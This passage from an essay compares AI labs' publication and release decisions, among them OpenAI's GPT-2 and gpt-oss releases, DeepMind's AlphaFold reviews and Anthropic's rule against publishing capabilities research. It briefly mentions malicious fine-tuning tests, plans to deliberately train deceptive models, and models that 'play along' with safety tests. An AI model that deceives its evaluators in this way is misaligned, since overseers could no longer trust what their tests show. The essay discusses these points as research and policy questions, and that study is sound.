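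Hugh Zhang (2019) raised a different complaint, about open science. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, he argued that AI had advanced quickly because researchers could immediately build on each other's released work, and that other labs might copy OpenAI's secrecy. He distinguished destructive technologies, like bombs, from deceptive ones, like fake photographs. He wanted as much publicity as possible for deceptive technologies because people who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a picture, while knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it. He also thought the samples were too incoherent to be dangerous, but later added a correction saying that he had linked to the wrong set and that the unselected samples were much closer to the ones OpenAI had showcased.

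In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, Eric Zelikman (2019) replied that text is different from photographs because people mostly use pictures to back up what they have been told in words, so they can manage with less trust in pictures. If people stop trusting words, he argued, the remedies are unpleasant, such as ending anonymity online or listening only to people they know. He was most worried about fake grassroots support, where thousands of short comments make an opinion look popular, because GPT-2 did not need to be coherent over a whole page to write them.

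Zhang and Zelikman disagreed less about delaying the release than their titles suggest. Zhang accepted a short delay if OpenAI committed to a date. Zelikman expected someone to copy the model within a few months whatever OpenAI did, but thought that time would give lawmakers a chance to respond. He would have supported a fixed delay if he had known how long lawmakers and researchers needed.

Cohen told MIT Technology Review that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for recognising their own output, so withholding them slowed down defenders more than copyists. OpenAI's results partly contradict this. OpenAI built its best detector from a different language model, which did better than a GPT-2 of the same size. The detector needed to learn from examples of the larger models' writing, but OpenAI had published a large collection of those in May, so defenders could get much of what they needed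 without the weights.

### Borrowing from computer security

OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics also drew on that field. Gokaslan, for example, pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them. Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides were too quick to apply ideas from computer security to AI.

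To judge whether publication helps attackers or defenders more, they also ask whether attackers could use the knowledge, how many more people would work on a defence, and how easily that defence would spread. A software patch, for example, can reach every computer automatically.

Flaws in locks are far harder to fix than flaws in software. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole system of locks. Fake text is more like the lock problem, because it exploits the ordinary ways people communicate.

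Shevlane and Dafoe's account also addresses the objection that a foreign government could build its own GPT-2. They agree that it could, and that it therefore gains little from a release. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use a model but could not have made it. Weights are especially useful to people who can't afford the training, so withholding them can hinder many lesser attackers even if it doesn't hinder the most capable. The main defenders against fake text include companies like Facebook, which employ their own AI researchers and depend less on what others publish.

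Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with OpenAI about replication. Labs often argue that publishing does no harm because someone else will soon publish the same thing, or because similar work is already public. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set such arguments aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every lab publishes because it expects the others to, the expectation fulfills itself. Their rule would remove the third factor from OpenAI's list and cast doubt on its reasoning from the rise in credibility score from 6.72 to 6.91. But a lab that follows the rule alone gives up the benefits of publishing and may prevent no harm.

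OpenAI did not consistently follow either approach. One reason it gave for releasing the 355-million-parameter model was that others were likely to replicate it. By November, other groups had released models larger than GPT-2, so the delay served mainly as an example. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field "a test case of a full staged release".

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will reduce security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases. They leave out the other benefits of open research, so they don't say whether OpenAI was right. They also had some connection to the decision, since Dafoe commented on drafts of OpenAI's announcement, and Brundage and Clark commented on their paper.

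### Later verdicts

OpenAI found no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused before its final release. This could mean that caution had prevented misuse or that the danger had never existed. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI wrote that people often misused its later models, which it offered through an online service, in ways other than those it had feared most. But automated propaganda did appear in a Russian campaign, which used AI to publish more articles on the fake news site DC Weekly without making them less credible, according to PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*.

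By March 2025 OpenAI was calling its treatment of GPT-2 "disproportionate", in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI explained that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, and so thought the only way to prepare was to practise by treating weak systems as dangerous. It now prefers the step-by-step releases that Altman described in 2026. The current text of *How we think about safety and alignment* uses the milder phrase "outsized caution".

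Brundage, who had left the company, accused it of rewriting history (Nolan (2025), *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). Much in the 2019 documents supports him. OpenAI justified the decision by citing disinformation and spam, and from May it was releasing models one after another and learning from each. But practice for AGI was at least part of the purpose. Clark told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that the field would need many examples of handling high-stakes research if it was to build AGI, and that OpenAI was creating one.

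### The gpt-oss weights, 2025

OpenAI next released the weights of a language model in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Altman had said in July that the models needed more safety tests first, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model until it reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. "High" is a danger threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling severe risks.

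*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI first published with the gpt-oss models, describes how OpenAI's researchers tested gpt-oss through "malicious fine-tuning". They trained it to be as capable as possible at hacking exercises and, with access to a web browser, at biological tasks related to creating threats. The fine-tuned model was weaker than o3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers and rated below its High capability level, but slightly better at biology than other open models. The researchers concluded that the release would add only limited new harm. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached High. Outside experts, including the evaluation group METR, reviewed the method, but METR (2025) says that it did not assess the merits of releasing the weights.

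Several of the 2019 factors reappear. Malicious fine-tuning is a proof of concept like the Middlebury study, though it took far more effort, and OpenAI again consulted experts. The comparison with other open models combines the 2019 replication factor with the reasoning OpenAI had applied to the credibility scores of 6.72 and 6.91. Unlike in 2019, OpenAI had a threshold, so outsiders could see what sort of result would have counted against release.

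Neither of the two questions concerns how people were using earlier models or how much human effort a misuse would take. OpenAI released both sizes on the same day, so it could not watch how people used the smaller one before deciding on the larger. Fake news and spam, OpenAI's reason for withholding GPT-2, were not among the three risks that the Preparedness Framework tracked: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A survey like Kreps and McCain's would not have affected the answer to either question.

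Shevlane and Dafoe's objection also applies to the comparison with other open models. As other developers publish more capable weights, OpenAI can release a more capable model and still find that it adds little. The High threshold does not rise with those releases, so it becomes the stricter test once open models get close to it.

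## DeepMind's review committee and the release of AlphaFold, 2020 to 2024

In 2020, DeepMind had to decide how much of AlphaFold to share. The system predicts the shapes of proteins, and someone might conceivably misuse it in biology. DeepMind consulted outside experts, put the question to an internal committee and made nearly all of it freely available.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape helps explain what the protein does and where a drug could attach to it. Finding the shape of a single protein by experiment used to take "many months or years", according to Eric Topol of the Scripps Research Translational Institute, quoted in TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023). AlphaFold predicts the shape in seconds from the order of the amino acids. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*,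 by Griffin, Howard and colleagues, says that before AlphaFold, biologists relied mainly on a public archive of about 200,000 structures found by experiment. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

### The Operating Principles

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues set out DeepMind's ten Operating Principles in the illustrations to their 2022 article on AlphaFold. Six commit DeepMind to social benefit, scientific excellence and integrity, safety and ethics, accountability to people, "sharing knowledge responsibly", and diversity, equity and inclusion. In the other four, DeepMind says it will not pursue weapons, surveillance technologies, technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, or technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

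Only "sharing knowledge responsibly" is directly about publishing. It starts from a commitment to share, whereas OpenAI's Charter predicted less publishing. But a lab could invoke "responsibly" to hold back almost anything, and Kavukcuoglu and colleagues do not define the word in the text of their article. They say that DeepMind's principles are consistent with those of its parent company. In its 2018 AI Principles, Google promised to "responsibly share AI knowledge" by publishing research and teaching materials that would help more people build useful applications. This commitment gives a reason to share knowledge but does not specify when sharing would be irresponsible.

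The four refusals are about what DeepMind builds, so they are little help in deciding what to publish. A publication review is hardest when a project is well meant but somebody else could use its results to do harm. The bans on weapons research and on technologies with an unlawful purpose don't cover a project like AlphaFold, whose purpose is to help biologists. The refusal about overall harm is the most relevant. To apply it, DeepMind would have to weigh a technology's benefits against the harm it does, which is roughly what it tried to do with AlphaFold.

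### The Institutional Review Committee

The Institutional Review Committee (IRC) weighed this at its meetings every two weeks. Because it reviewed projects and collaborations as well as papers, it could in principle redirect work long before there were results to withhold. Its members rotated and came from many fields, which made it less likely that only people enthusiastic about a paper would review it.

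Kavukcuoglu and colleagues write that the members would regularly find ways to spread a technology's benefits, pick out projects that needed more outside advice, and "suggest areas of research and applications to change or slow". These are advisory powers. DeepMind did not say whether the committee could stop a paper against its authors' wishes, or who would decide if the committee and the authors disagreed.

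It also did not say how work reached the committee. A group that meets about 26 times a year can hardly read every paper from a large laboratory closely, so somebody presumably chose which ones it should review. If the authors or their managers chose, the review depended on how well they recognized papers that might cause problems.

### How DeepMind reviewed AlphaFold

DeepMind began the review while preparing for the 2020 round of CASP, a contest held every two years in which research groups predict protein structures that experimenters have only recently worked out. It realised that AlphaFold might do very well, and asked how the system could speed up biology, what the unintended consequences might be, and how to share it responsibly.

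DeepMind lacked much of the relevant expertise, so it consulted more than 30 specialists in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields. It was initially cautious about accidents and deliberate misuse. The specialists persuaded it that AlphaFold "would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins", because many practical barriers would remain. Many also argued strongly that free access would do the most good, since AlphaFold was useful across so much of science.

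The specialists persuaded DeepMind to publish AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, which it had considered leaving out. AlphaFold gives each part of a prediction a confidence score, and the specialists wanted the low-scoring predictions kept and clearly labeled so that biologists could decide for themselves when to trust the system and when to run an experiment. Low scores are also useful because, as TNW explains, they are a good sign that a protein is naturally disordered, meaning that it has no fixed shape to predict. The decision to keep these predictions is the clearest documented change that came out of the review.

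The specialists also worried that a free tool would mostly help well-funded scientists. They urged DeepMind to work directly with people studying neglected tropical diseases, which get little research money.

The IRC then endorsed several releases. DeepMind published two papers in *Nature* with open-source code, and soon added an online notebook where anyone could enter a protein sequence and get a predicted structure. With the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public body, it opened a free database that at first included every human protein and by 2022 covered nearly all catalogued proteins. The package also included labels showing which predictions were high or low confidence, and partnerships with groups working on Chagas disease, leishmaniasis and enzymes that break down plastic.

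It is unclear whether DeepMind left viral proteins out of the database because of misuse risk. In July 2022 Hassabis told reporters that DeepMind had made some adjustments after the risk assessment, to be "careful" with the structures of viral proteins, which suggests that it did. But a DeepMind spokesperson later said that the company had left them out for technical reasons, according to TIME's *Google's AI Lab, DeepMind, Offers 'Gift to Humanity' with Protein Structure Solution*. Both explanations could be partly true. If the spokesperson was right, the review did not lead DeepMind to withhold anything that outsiders know of.

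Ewan Birney, who directed the institute that hosted the database, told reporters that access to protein structures was far less risky than access to some drug-discovery software. Researchers at a drug company had recently shown that, with small changes, their software would generate designs for nerve agents and other poisons. He thought that if someone did use AlphaFold to design something dangerous, many more scientists could use it to look for an antidote. Birney had joined the project, so he was not a neutral judge of it, but the distinction between describing existing molecules and inventing harmful ones came up again in DeepMind's later reviews.

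### What seems to have counted

DeepMind did not publish a list of criteria for releasing AlphaFold. The four criteria below are inferences from what Kavukcuoglu and colleagues reported, and the committee may have considered others.

- Whether the release would make harm meaningfully easier, given everything else an attacker would still need.
- How many fields could use the work. The more widely useful it is, the stronger the case for free access.
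- Whether users could tell a reliable result from an unreliable one.
- Whether the benefits would reach poorly funded fields as well as rich ones.

Only the added danger looks like a reason to refuse publication. The other criteria either favour publication or affect its form, as with the confidence labels. DeepMind did not say how much easier harm would have to become to count as "meaningfully" easier, so the finding is difficult to apply to another paper. DeepMind warned that future advances would need their own careful evaluation.

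In its explanation, DeepMind did not say whether it had considered how soon others would copy AlphaFold, a question OpenAI had asked about GPT-2. It also did not mention the risk of speeding up AI as a whole, which had mattered to OpenAI too, but this omission is understandable because AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins.

DeepMind could afford to be generous because it made its first profit in 2020, earning $60 million entirely by selling AI to other parts of Google's parent company, Alphabet. A spokesperson told TIME that anyone could use AlphaFold's code and data, even commercially, under licences that DeepMind could not revoke. But Hassabis said this openness might not last, because researchers would have to consider "not necessarily open sourcing everything" if future systems carried risks.

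### AlphaMissense and the weights DeepMind kept

DeepMind did hold more back from the next two prominent systems that it built on AlphaFold, but for different reasons.

| Release | What DeepMind shared | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, 2021–2022 | Papers, code, over 200 million predictions | Predictions for viral proteins | Technical |
| AlphaMissense, September 2023 | Paper, code, predictions for human proteins | Trained weights | Misuse |
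| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Paper, outline of the algorithms, a limited online service | Code, trained weights | Commercial |
| AlphaFold 3, November 2024 | Code, and weights for approved applicants | Any right to commercial use | Presumably the same |

AlphaMissense estimates whether a missense mutation, a genetic change that swaps one amino acid in a protein for another, is likely to cause disease. DeepMind's researchers made it by training AlphaFold further on mutations found in humans and other primates. It classified 89% of the 71 million possible human missense mutations as either probably harmful or probably harmless.

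In the paper, DeepMind said it had withheld parts of the model to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications", as quoted in Undark's *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source*. Its responsible AI team and an unnamed outside biosafety expert had assessed the decision. DeepMind had released predictions only for human proteins, but the weights would presumably have let people score mutations in other organisms, including dangerous ones.

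DeepMind withheld the model's trained weights to prevent misuse, and was quiet about it. Google DeepMind's *A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases* (2023) announced that the lab had open-sourced the code but did not mention the weights. In the material accompanying the code, the lab listed them under the heading "What we don't provide". A note since added to the announcement says the lab lifted a ban on commercial use of the predictions in March 2024. For the first six months, therefore, it restricted the weights for safety and the predictions for what looks like a commercial reason.

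Bryce Johnson, the doctoral student who wrote the Undark article, thought releasing the code without the weights was a good compromise. Other scientists could test the method by rebuilding the model, which is slow and expensive, but someone with bad intentions could not just download it. The time and money needed to rebuild the model are the only protection, as they were with GPT-2, so the protection will weaken as computing gets cheaper.

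### AlphaFold 3 and its missing code

AlphaFold 3 appeared in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs, while its predecessor concentrated on proteins. DeepMind developed AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Alphabet launched in 2021. Hassabis was chief executive of both, according to Fortune (2024).

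On the day of the launch, DeepMind published its biosecurity document, in which Griffin and colleagues concluded that AlphaFold 3 "can be safely released" because it did not materially increase risk compared with the best structure-prediction tools already available. DeepMind's responsible-development team had assessed the risks and benefits with the AlphaFold researchers and outside experts, and DeepMind's internal Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) had reviewed the assessment. Over the years, the lab had consulted more than 50 specialists in subjects from virology to national security.

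Biosecurity experts mostly worry about chatbots that could coach an attacker and design tools that could invent a more harmful pathogen or toxin. Griffin and colleagues wrote that AlphaFold 3 was neither, because it predicts the structure of a molecule that the user already has in mind. The public archive of experimental structures also already included viruses and other pathogens. They accepted that AlphaFold had helped others build design tools, but treated those as a separate problem.

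Comparing a new model with the tools already available has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison of each GPT-2 model with the one before, because the baseline can include the developer's own earlier releases. In 2024, the available tools included AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind had released for free.

DeepMind did impose one safety restriction, blocking a small number of viral protein sequences on the AlphaFold Server, the website through which it offered AlphaFold 3. Griffin and colleagues presented this as a trial of screening methods that more powerful models might need later, not as something AlphaFold 3 required.

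The other limits had little to do with biosecurity. Users could make ten predictions a day, which DeepMind soon raised to 20. They could not use the results commercially, and they had to choose small molecules from a fixed list, so they could not run the model on a new drug they had designed. Meanwhile Isomorphic Labs' *Rational drug design with AlphaFold 3* described how the company's drug designers were using the model. The daily quota may have been meant to limit computing costs, but the fixed list is hard to explain except as a way to protect Isomorphic. Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's science work, came close to saying so. Undark quotes him telling a *Nature* reporter that DeepMind wanted scientists to have access while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery".

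The journal brought up safety. *Nature* normally expects authors to make their code available. Its editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the exception for this paper by saying that the journal considers many factors, including "the potential implications for biosecurity", according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She was describing the journal's general policy and did not say biosecurity had decided this case. John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, had told the press that the benefits to science far outweighed the marginal biosecurity risks. A reader who saw only Skipper's statement could easily have concluded that DeepMind was withholding the code for safety. Johnson looked for a statement from DeepMind giving that reason and found none.

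### The protest

Scientists began to complain within an hour of publication. Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. He and nine others sent the journal a letter of protest, which had more than 1,000 signatures by the end of May. They objected that nobody could check the paper's main claims, especially those about drugs, on a website that didn't accept new drug molecules. DeepMind had supplied pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms in nearly plain language, but the scientists estimated that turning this into a working program would take months.

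Outsiders also lost the chance to improve the system. Other groups had adapted AlphaFold 2's open code for large batches of proteins and for particular protein types, uses that DeepMind had not provided for. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University told GEN, in its article *AlphaFold 3 angst*, that researchers had learned a great deal by studying where AlphaFold 2 succeeded and failed. They could not do this with AlphaFold 3 until DeepMind released the weights or someone reproduced the model. His group had started trying to reproduce it from the pseudocode.

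DeepMind quickly relented, and Kohli and Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic announced on social media that they were working on releasing the model, including the weights, for academic use within six months. According to Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, DeepMind released the code on 11 November, within that period, and researchers could apply for the weights through a form, with approval taking two or three days.

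Companies could use AlphaFold 2 freely, but this release, which people called open source, banned commercial use. The ban protected Isomorphic from competitors, while academics, who had protested loudest, got most of what they wanted. Both outcomes fit the commercial reason. The approval form is more ambiguous, since the lab could use it to screen out dangerous applicants as well as companies.

The November release also makes it implausible that safety was the main reason for withholding the code in May. Griffin and colleagues had already judged the model safe to release, and the visible change between May and November was the protest. Public pressure can reasonably end commercial secrecy of this kind, but 1,000 signatures would have been a poor reason to release weights that DeepMind believed were dangerous.

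Isomorphic has since shared much less. In February 2026 it announced a more powerful successor, IsoDDE, in a 27-page technical report that Scientific American found offered "scant insight into how to achieve similar results". The model is proprietary. That July, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs said in *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) that they would use their newest biology systems to help selected partners design vaccines and other countermeasures. Hassabis had suggested in 2022 that risky systems might need forms of access other than open source. Limiting access to selected partners is one such form, though it also suits a company that sells drug discovery.

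### The councils and the principles since 2022

The RSC seems to be the IRC under a new name. Griffin and colleagues wrote that the RSC had worked with researchers since before AlphaFold's first release in 2021, work that the 2022 article had attributed to the IRC. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* calls the RSC a "longstanding internal review group". As of March 2026 its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, works with the RSC on extreme risks from powerful future systems.

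In 2022 the lab said the IRC evaluated "projects, papers, and collaborations", and it now says the RSC evaluates "research, projects and collaborations". The lab no longer expressly says its committee reviews papers, but "research" should include them, so this may only be a change of wording.

More important, the standard for these reviews changed. The 2022 article put DeepMind's own Operating Principles at the centre of the lab's decisions. By September 2024 the lab said the RSC judged research against Google's AI Principles (slides by Belias, 2024, *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI*). In February 2025 Google rewrote those principles and dropped its pledges not to pursue weapons, surveillance or technologies likely to cause overall harm. Hassabis and another Google executive, James Manyika, announced the revision and wrote that there was a global competition for leadership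 in AI and that democracies should win it (Benzinga, *Google DeepMind has change of heart*).

The standard that the RSC applies therefore no longer includes three of DeepMind's four refusals. The lab may still hold to them under its Operating Principles, but it does not mention those principles when describing the RSC. According to the 2024 slides, DeepMind had also signed separate pledges against using its technology for lethal autonomous weapons.

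Google had previously undertaken to share AI knowledge by publishing research. The closest heading in its February 2025 announcement, as quoted by Common Dreams (2025), is "Collaborative Progress, Together". Under it, Google says that it learns from others and builds technology that "empowers others to harness AI positively". A company can empower others by selling access to a model, without publishing research.

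Google's *Progress Report* (2026), its annual account of responsible AI, describes the controls on new models in some detail. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind "approves model releases", a firmer power than any the lab has attributed to the IRC or the RSC. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, gives advice on long-term risks and opportunities. The report doesn't mention the RSC or any procedure for reviewing papers. Most of it is about products, so the omission doesn't show that the reviews have ended. The 2022 article has more information on how Google DeepMind decides whether to publish a paper.

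### Whether the review is strict

DeepMind has never named a paper that its committee rejected or required changes to. Critics can fairly say that outsiders cannot tell whether the committee's review is demanding or a formality.

AlphaFold is weak evidence on this point, because DeepMind chose the example and it was an easy case. The benefits were enormous and the experts agreed that the danger was slight, so even a strict committee would have approved it. The review does seem to have been more than a formality, since DeepMind kept the low-confidence predictions in the release on the experts' advice. Outsiders can see from this that DeepMind listened to the experts, but not how much danger it would accept.

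AlphaMissense is better evidence, since DeepMind withheld its weights for safety and said so in the paper. This shows that someone at the lab was willing to refuse part of a release. However, the people named as assessing that decision were the responsible AI team and an outside expert, and it is unknown whether the IRC played any part.

DeepMind could reply that a good review leaves few refusals to report. If the committee warns a team early, the team drops the dangerous part or never starts the work, and no paper is rejected. Researchers who expect the committee to object may also censor themselves. This is plausible, but a lab with an ineffective committee would give the same explanation.

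The title or topic of a refused paper can sometimes draw attention to the hazard, and the lab could give this as a reason not to name such papers. It could still publish how many papers the council reviewed in a year, how many it changed, delayed or stopped, and whether the reason was misuse or something else, because these figures would not reveal the hazard. Navaie's proposed public log, which lists withheld material only by category, would disclose a little more. The totals would not prove that the council had made the right decisions, but if it had changed nothing in several hundred papers, it would need to explain why.

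Such a count might still miss the most contested decision, which was to withhold the code for AlphaFold 3. DeepMind has said that the RSC gave feedback on the model's release, but not who decided to withhold the code. The reason was commercial, and the RSC, which reviews research for responsibility and safety, may have had no say in it. The same may be true of the embargo on strategic papers that the press reported in 2025.

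## Anthropic's rule against publishing capabilities research, 2023

On 8 March 2023, Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety*, a long account of why the company exists and what it works on. Anthropic sorts its research there into three areas and says that it generally doesn't publish the first, capabilities research. DeepMind described who reviewed its work but did not name a kind of research that it would normally withhold.

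| Area | Aim | Some of Anthropic's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Make AI systems generally better at any sort of task | More efficient language models, better algorithms for reinforcement learning |
| Alignment capabilities | Train systems to be more helpful, honest, harmless and reliable | RLHF, Constitutional AI |
| Alignment science | Find out whether systems really are aligned, and how well the training methods work | Mechanistic interpretability, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour |

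An AI system is aligned if it behaves as people intend, so the second and third areas are both safety research. Anthropic compares them to the two teams in a security exercise, one building defences and the other looking for holes. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, which reduces the need for human raters. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what computations a model performs internally.

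### Why Anthropic withholds it

Anthropic gives one reason for the rule: "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It worries about misuse elsewhere in the document, but doesn't give that as a reason for withholding research.

Anthropic gives two reasons to worry about rapid AI progress. If an AI system becomes much more competent than the people checking it, they may miss its mistakes, as a chess novice misses a grandmaster's. Rapid progress could also upset economies and the balance of power between countries, and push companies or governments into deploying systems they can't trust. Anthropic writes that it might prefer the change to take centuries, but that it has to prepare for what it expects.

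Anthropic offers no evidence that withholding its methods slows other labs, and part of its own analysis suggests that the effect was small in 2023. It names data, computing power and better algorithms as the main sources of progress, and attributes the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 mostly to using about 250 times as much computing power. Rivals could keep buying more computing power whatever Anthropic published.

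Some of Anthropic's founders had published work that the rule would probably have covered. In 2019, while at OpenAI, they developed scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more computing power and data. Anthropic says these results partly justified training GPT-3, and it cites them as a reason to expect rapid progress. Scaling laws also help safety researchers anticipate what is coming, so the case for withholding them is not quite clear-cut.

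### Holding back Claude

Anthropic also says it tries to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", meaning those of the most advanced AI at a given time, whether or not it publishes anything about them. A demonstration doesn't reveal the method, but it shows rivals that something is possible and perhaps worth paying for.

Anthropic gives Claude as its example. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By March 2023, Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

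Anthropic therefore withheld a whole product, and its explanation includes a condition for ending the secrecy, which OpenAI's Charter lacked. But Anthropic stated the condition only after deciding that Claude had met it, and didn't say how it had measured the gap between Claude and the public systems or how small the gap had to be. One early reader noticed that a gap can shrink without closing, which suggests that Claude was still somewhat ahead when Anthropic began deploying it.

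The condition also depends on other companies, since the faster they release better models, the sooner Anthropic can release its own. Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to OpenAI's reasoning about replication applies here too. If each lab waits only until the others have nearly caught up, they can all keep advancing without any of them feeling responsible for the pace.

It is uncertain whether the delay slowed anyone down. Some readers credited Anthropic with giving up the investment and attention it could have won by releasing Claude before ChatGPT. One critic guessed, with about 30% confidence and without offering proof, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If he was right, demonstrating Claude caused some of the harm that Anthropic had hoped to avoid by delaying its release.

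### Research that fits two categories

Anthropic classifies research by its aim but withholds it because of the effect publication could have. A method invented to make a model safer can still speed up the field, so work classified as safety research can have the effect that Anthropic withholds research to avoid.

Anthropic puts RLHF under alignment capabilities and accepts that work of this kind is often "pragmatically useful and economically valuable". It argues that later safety techniques grew out of RLHF, and says that more honest models can help people do alignment research. It also hopes that if safety work makes models more valuable, other developers will invest more in safety.

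A technique that makes models more valuable gives companies a reason to invest in safety, but also a reason to invest in bigger models. Anthropic doesn't estimate which effect is larger. It could reasonably answer that it is better for every lab to train models to avoid harmful answers than for only one to do so, even if every lab's product also sells better. That would be a reason to accept some acceleration, but it wouldn't show that RLHF avoids it.

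Constitutional AI is an even more awkward case. Anthropic had published it and lists it among its safety techniques. But earlier in the same document, Anthropic cites the method's reduced need for human feedback as an early sign that AI is starting to speed up AI research, a process that makes the company nervous.

A reader raised a related question in an online discussion of the document. Much of what made Claude useful in 2022 presumably came from RLHF and similar methods, so if Anthropic feared that releasing Claude would add to the race, shouldn't it sometimes withhold those methods too? One possible answer is that an impressive finished product attracts more money and imitators than a paper does, though a competitor can learn more from the paper about how to build its own.

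Interpretability research raises the same problem, even though it is meant to explain models rather than improve them. The reader's example was Hyena, a language model design from a Stanford laboratory. Its inventors wanted to match the transformer, the standard design, while handling much longer texts with far less computing. They cited several of Anthropic's interpretability results as motivation and wrote that progress in interpretability had made their work possible. The reader therefore suggested that researchers should perhaps keep more interpretability work private.

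Hyena shows that safety research can lead to capabilities research, though a generous acknowledgement is a poor measure of how much the earlier work contributed. The case for sharing safety research is also strong. Anthropic hopes that interpretability will one day reveal whether a model is only "playing along" with safety tests. If it does, every lab with a powerful model will need the technique, because a lab that hasn't seen the research may unknowingly deploy a deceptive model.

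An Anthropic researcher replied that the company did not regard any area of research as automatically safe to publish. For each release, it weighed the expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up capabilities. Hard cases went through a formal review for information that might be dangerous to spread.

This makes the three areas less decisive than they look in the document. Anthropic may decide not to publish an interpretability paper, and the word "generally" allows it to publish a capabilities paper. The label seems to give Anthropic's staff an idea of what to expect, but the decision depends on the particular paper.

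The three areas also do little to identify research that someone could misuse. Anthropic planned to study deception by deliberately training small models to be deceptive, and acknowledged that such work means bringing out abilities it considers dangerous. As a safeguard, it did not plan to run these experiments on models capable of serious harm. It did not explain how it would decide whether to publish the training method. A paper describing that method would count as alignment science, the area least likely to fall under the rule against publishing, even though the risk of misuse might be a good reason to withhold it.

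### Papers and products

Many of Anthropic's critics think the company adds more to the AI race by building and selling powerful models than it could by publishing papers. Revenue from a successful model funds the next one, and competitors feel they have to respond. A company that withholds a training method but sells the resulting model may be avoiding only the smaller of its two contributions to the race.

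In its defence, Anthropic said in 2023 that it could not do its safety research without such models. It argued that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety techniques work only on large models. Anthropic admitted that this created a difficult trade-off. It wanted to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but thought too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

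This is a better reason to build the models than to sell them, since Anthropic did safety research on Claude for months before offering it to the public. The usual reason given for selling them is that large models are expensive and sales help pay for them. Anthropic also argues in the document that a lab needs practice in putting safety research into real systems.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded part of the criticism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic behaves responsibly and competitors copy it to attract recruits and customers. He writes that the strategy works better if Anthropic leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says the company has handled this tension imperfectly, but maintains that its record supports the strategy overall.

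The criticism affects how much credit the rule deserves. An outsider judging whether Anthropic is slowing or hastening AI progress should look first at the models it trains and releases. But the criticism does not show that Anthropic should publish its capabilities research. If selling Claude speeds up the race, publishing the methods behind it would probably speed up the race further.

### A rule that is good for business

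The rule also suits Anthropic commercially, since it sells AI. Anthropic's examples of capabilities research are more efficient models and better reinforcement learning. Competitors would most like to read about this kind of work, so the secrecy alone is not evidence of Anthropic's motive.

Better evidence comes from decisions where avoiding acceleration and making a profit called for different choices. By holding back Claude in 2022, Anthropic gave up a chance to be first with a popular chatbot. A purely commercial company would have needed some other reason to wait, such as doubts about whether the product was ready. Anthropic also gave competitors a valuable technique for free by publishing Constitutional AI, which a company that only wanted to protect its advantage would have kept secret.

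Neither decision settles the matter. Research papers also bring in recruits and good publicity, and a company can publish one method while protecting the ones that matter most. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a good part of its commercial lead, for its mission. That claim concerns the company's general character and doesn't explain why it keeps a particular training method secret.

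Anthropic's motive may not matter much for predicting what it will publish, as long as avoiding acceleration and protecting its commercial position are both reasons to withhold research. The motive would matter if one of those reasons disappeared. Suppose all the leading labs discovered the same method. Publishing it would then hardly speed them up, so the concern about acceleration would weaken, but Anthropic might still want to keep the method from smaller companies. If it kept withholding the method, outsiders would have better grounds for suspecting a commercial motive.

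### What "generally" leaves open

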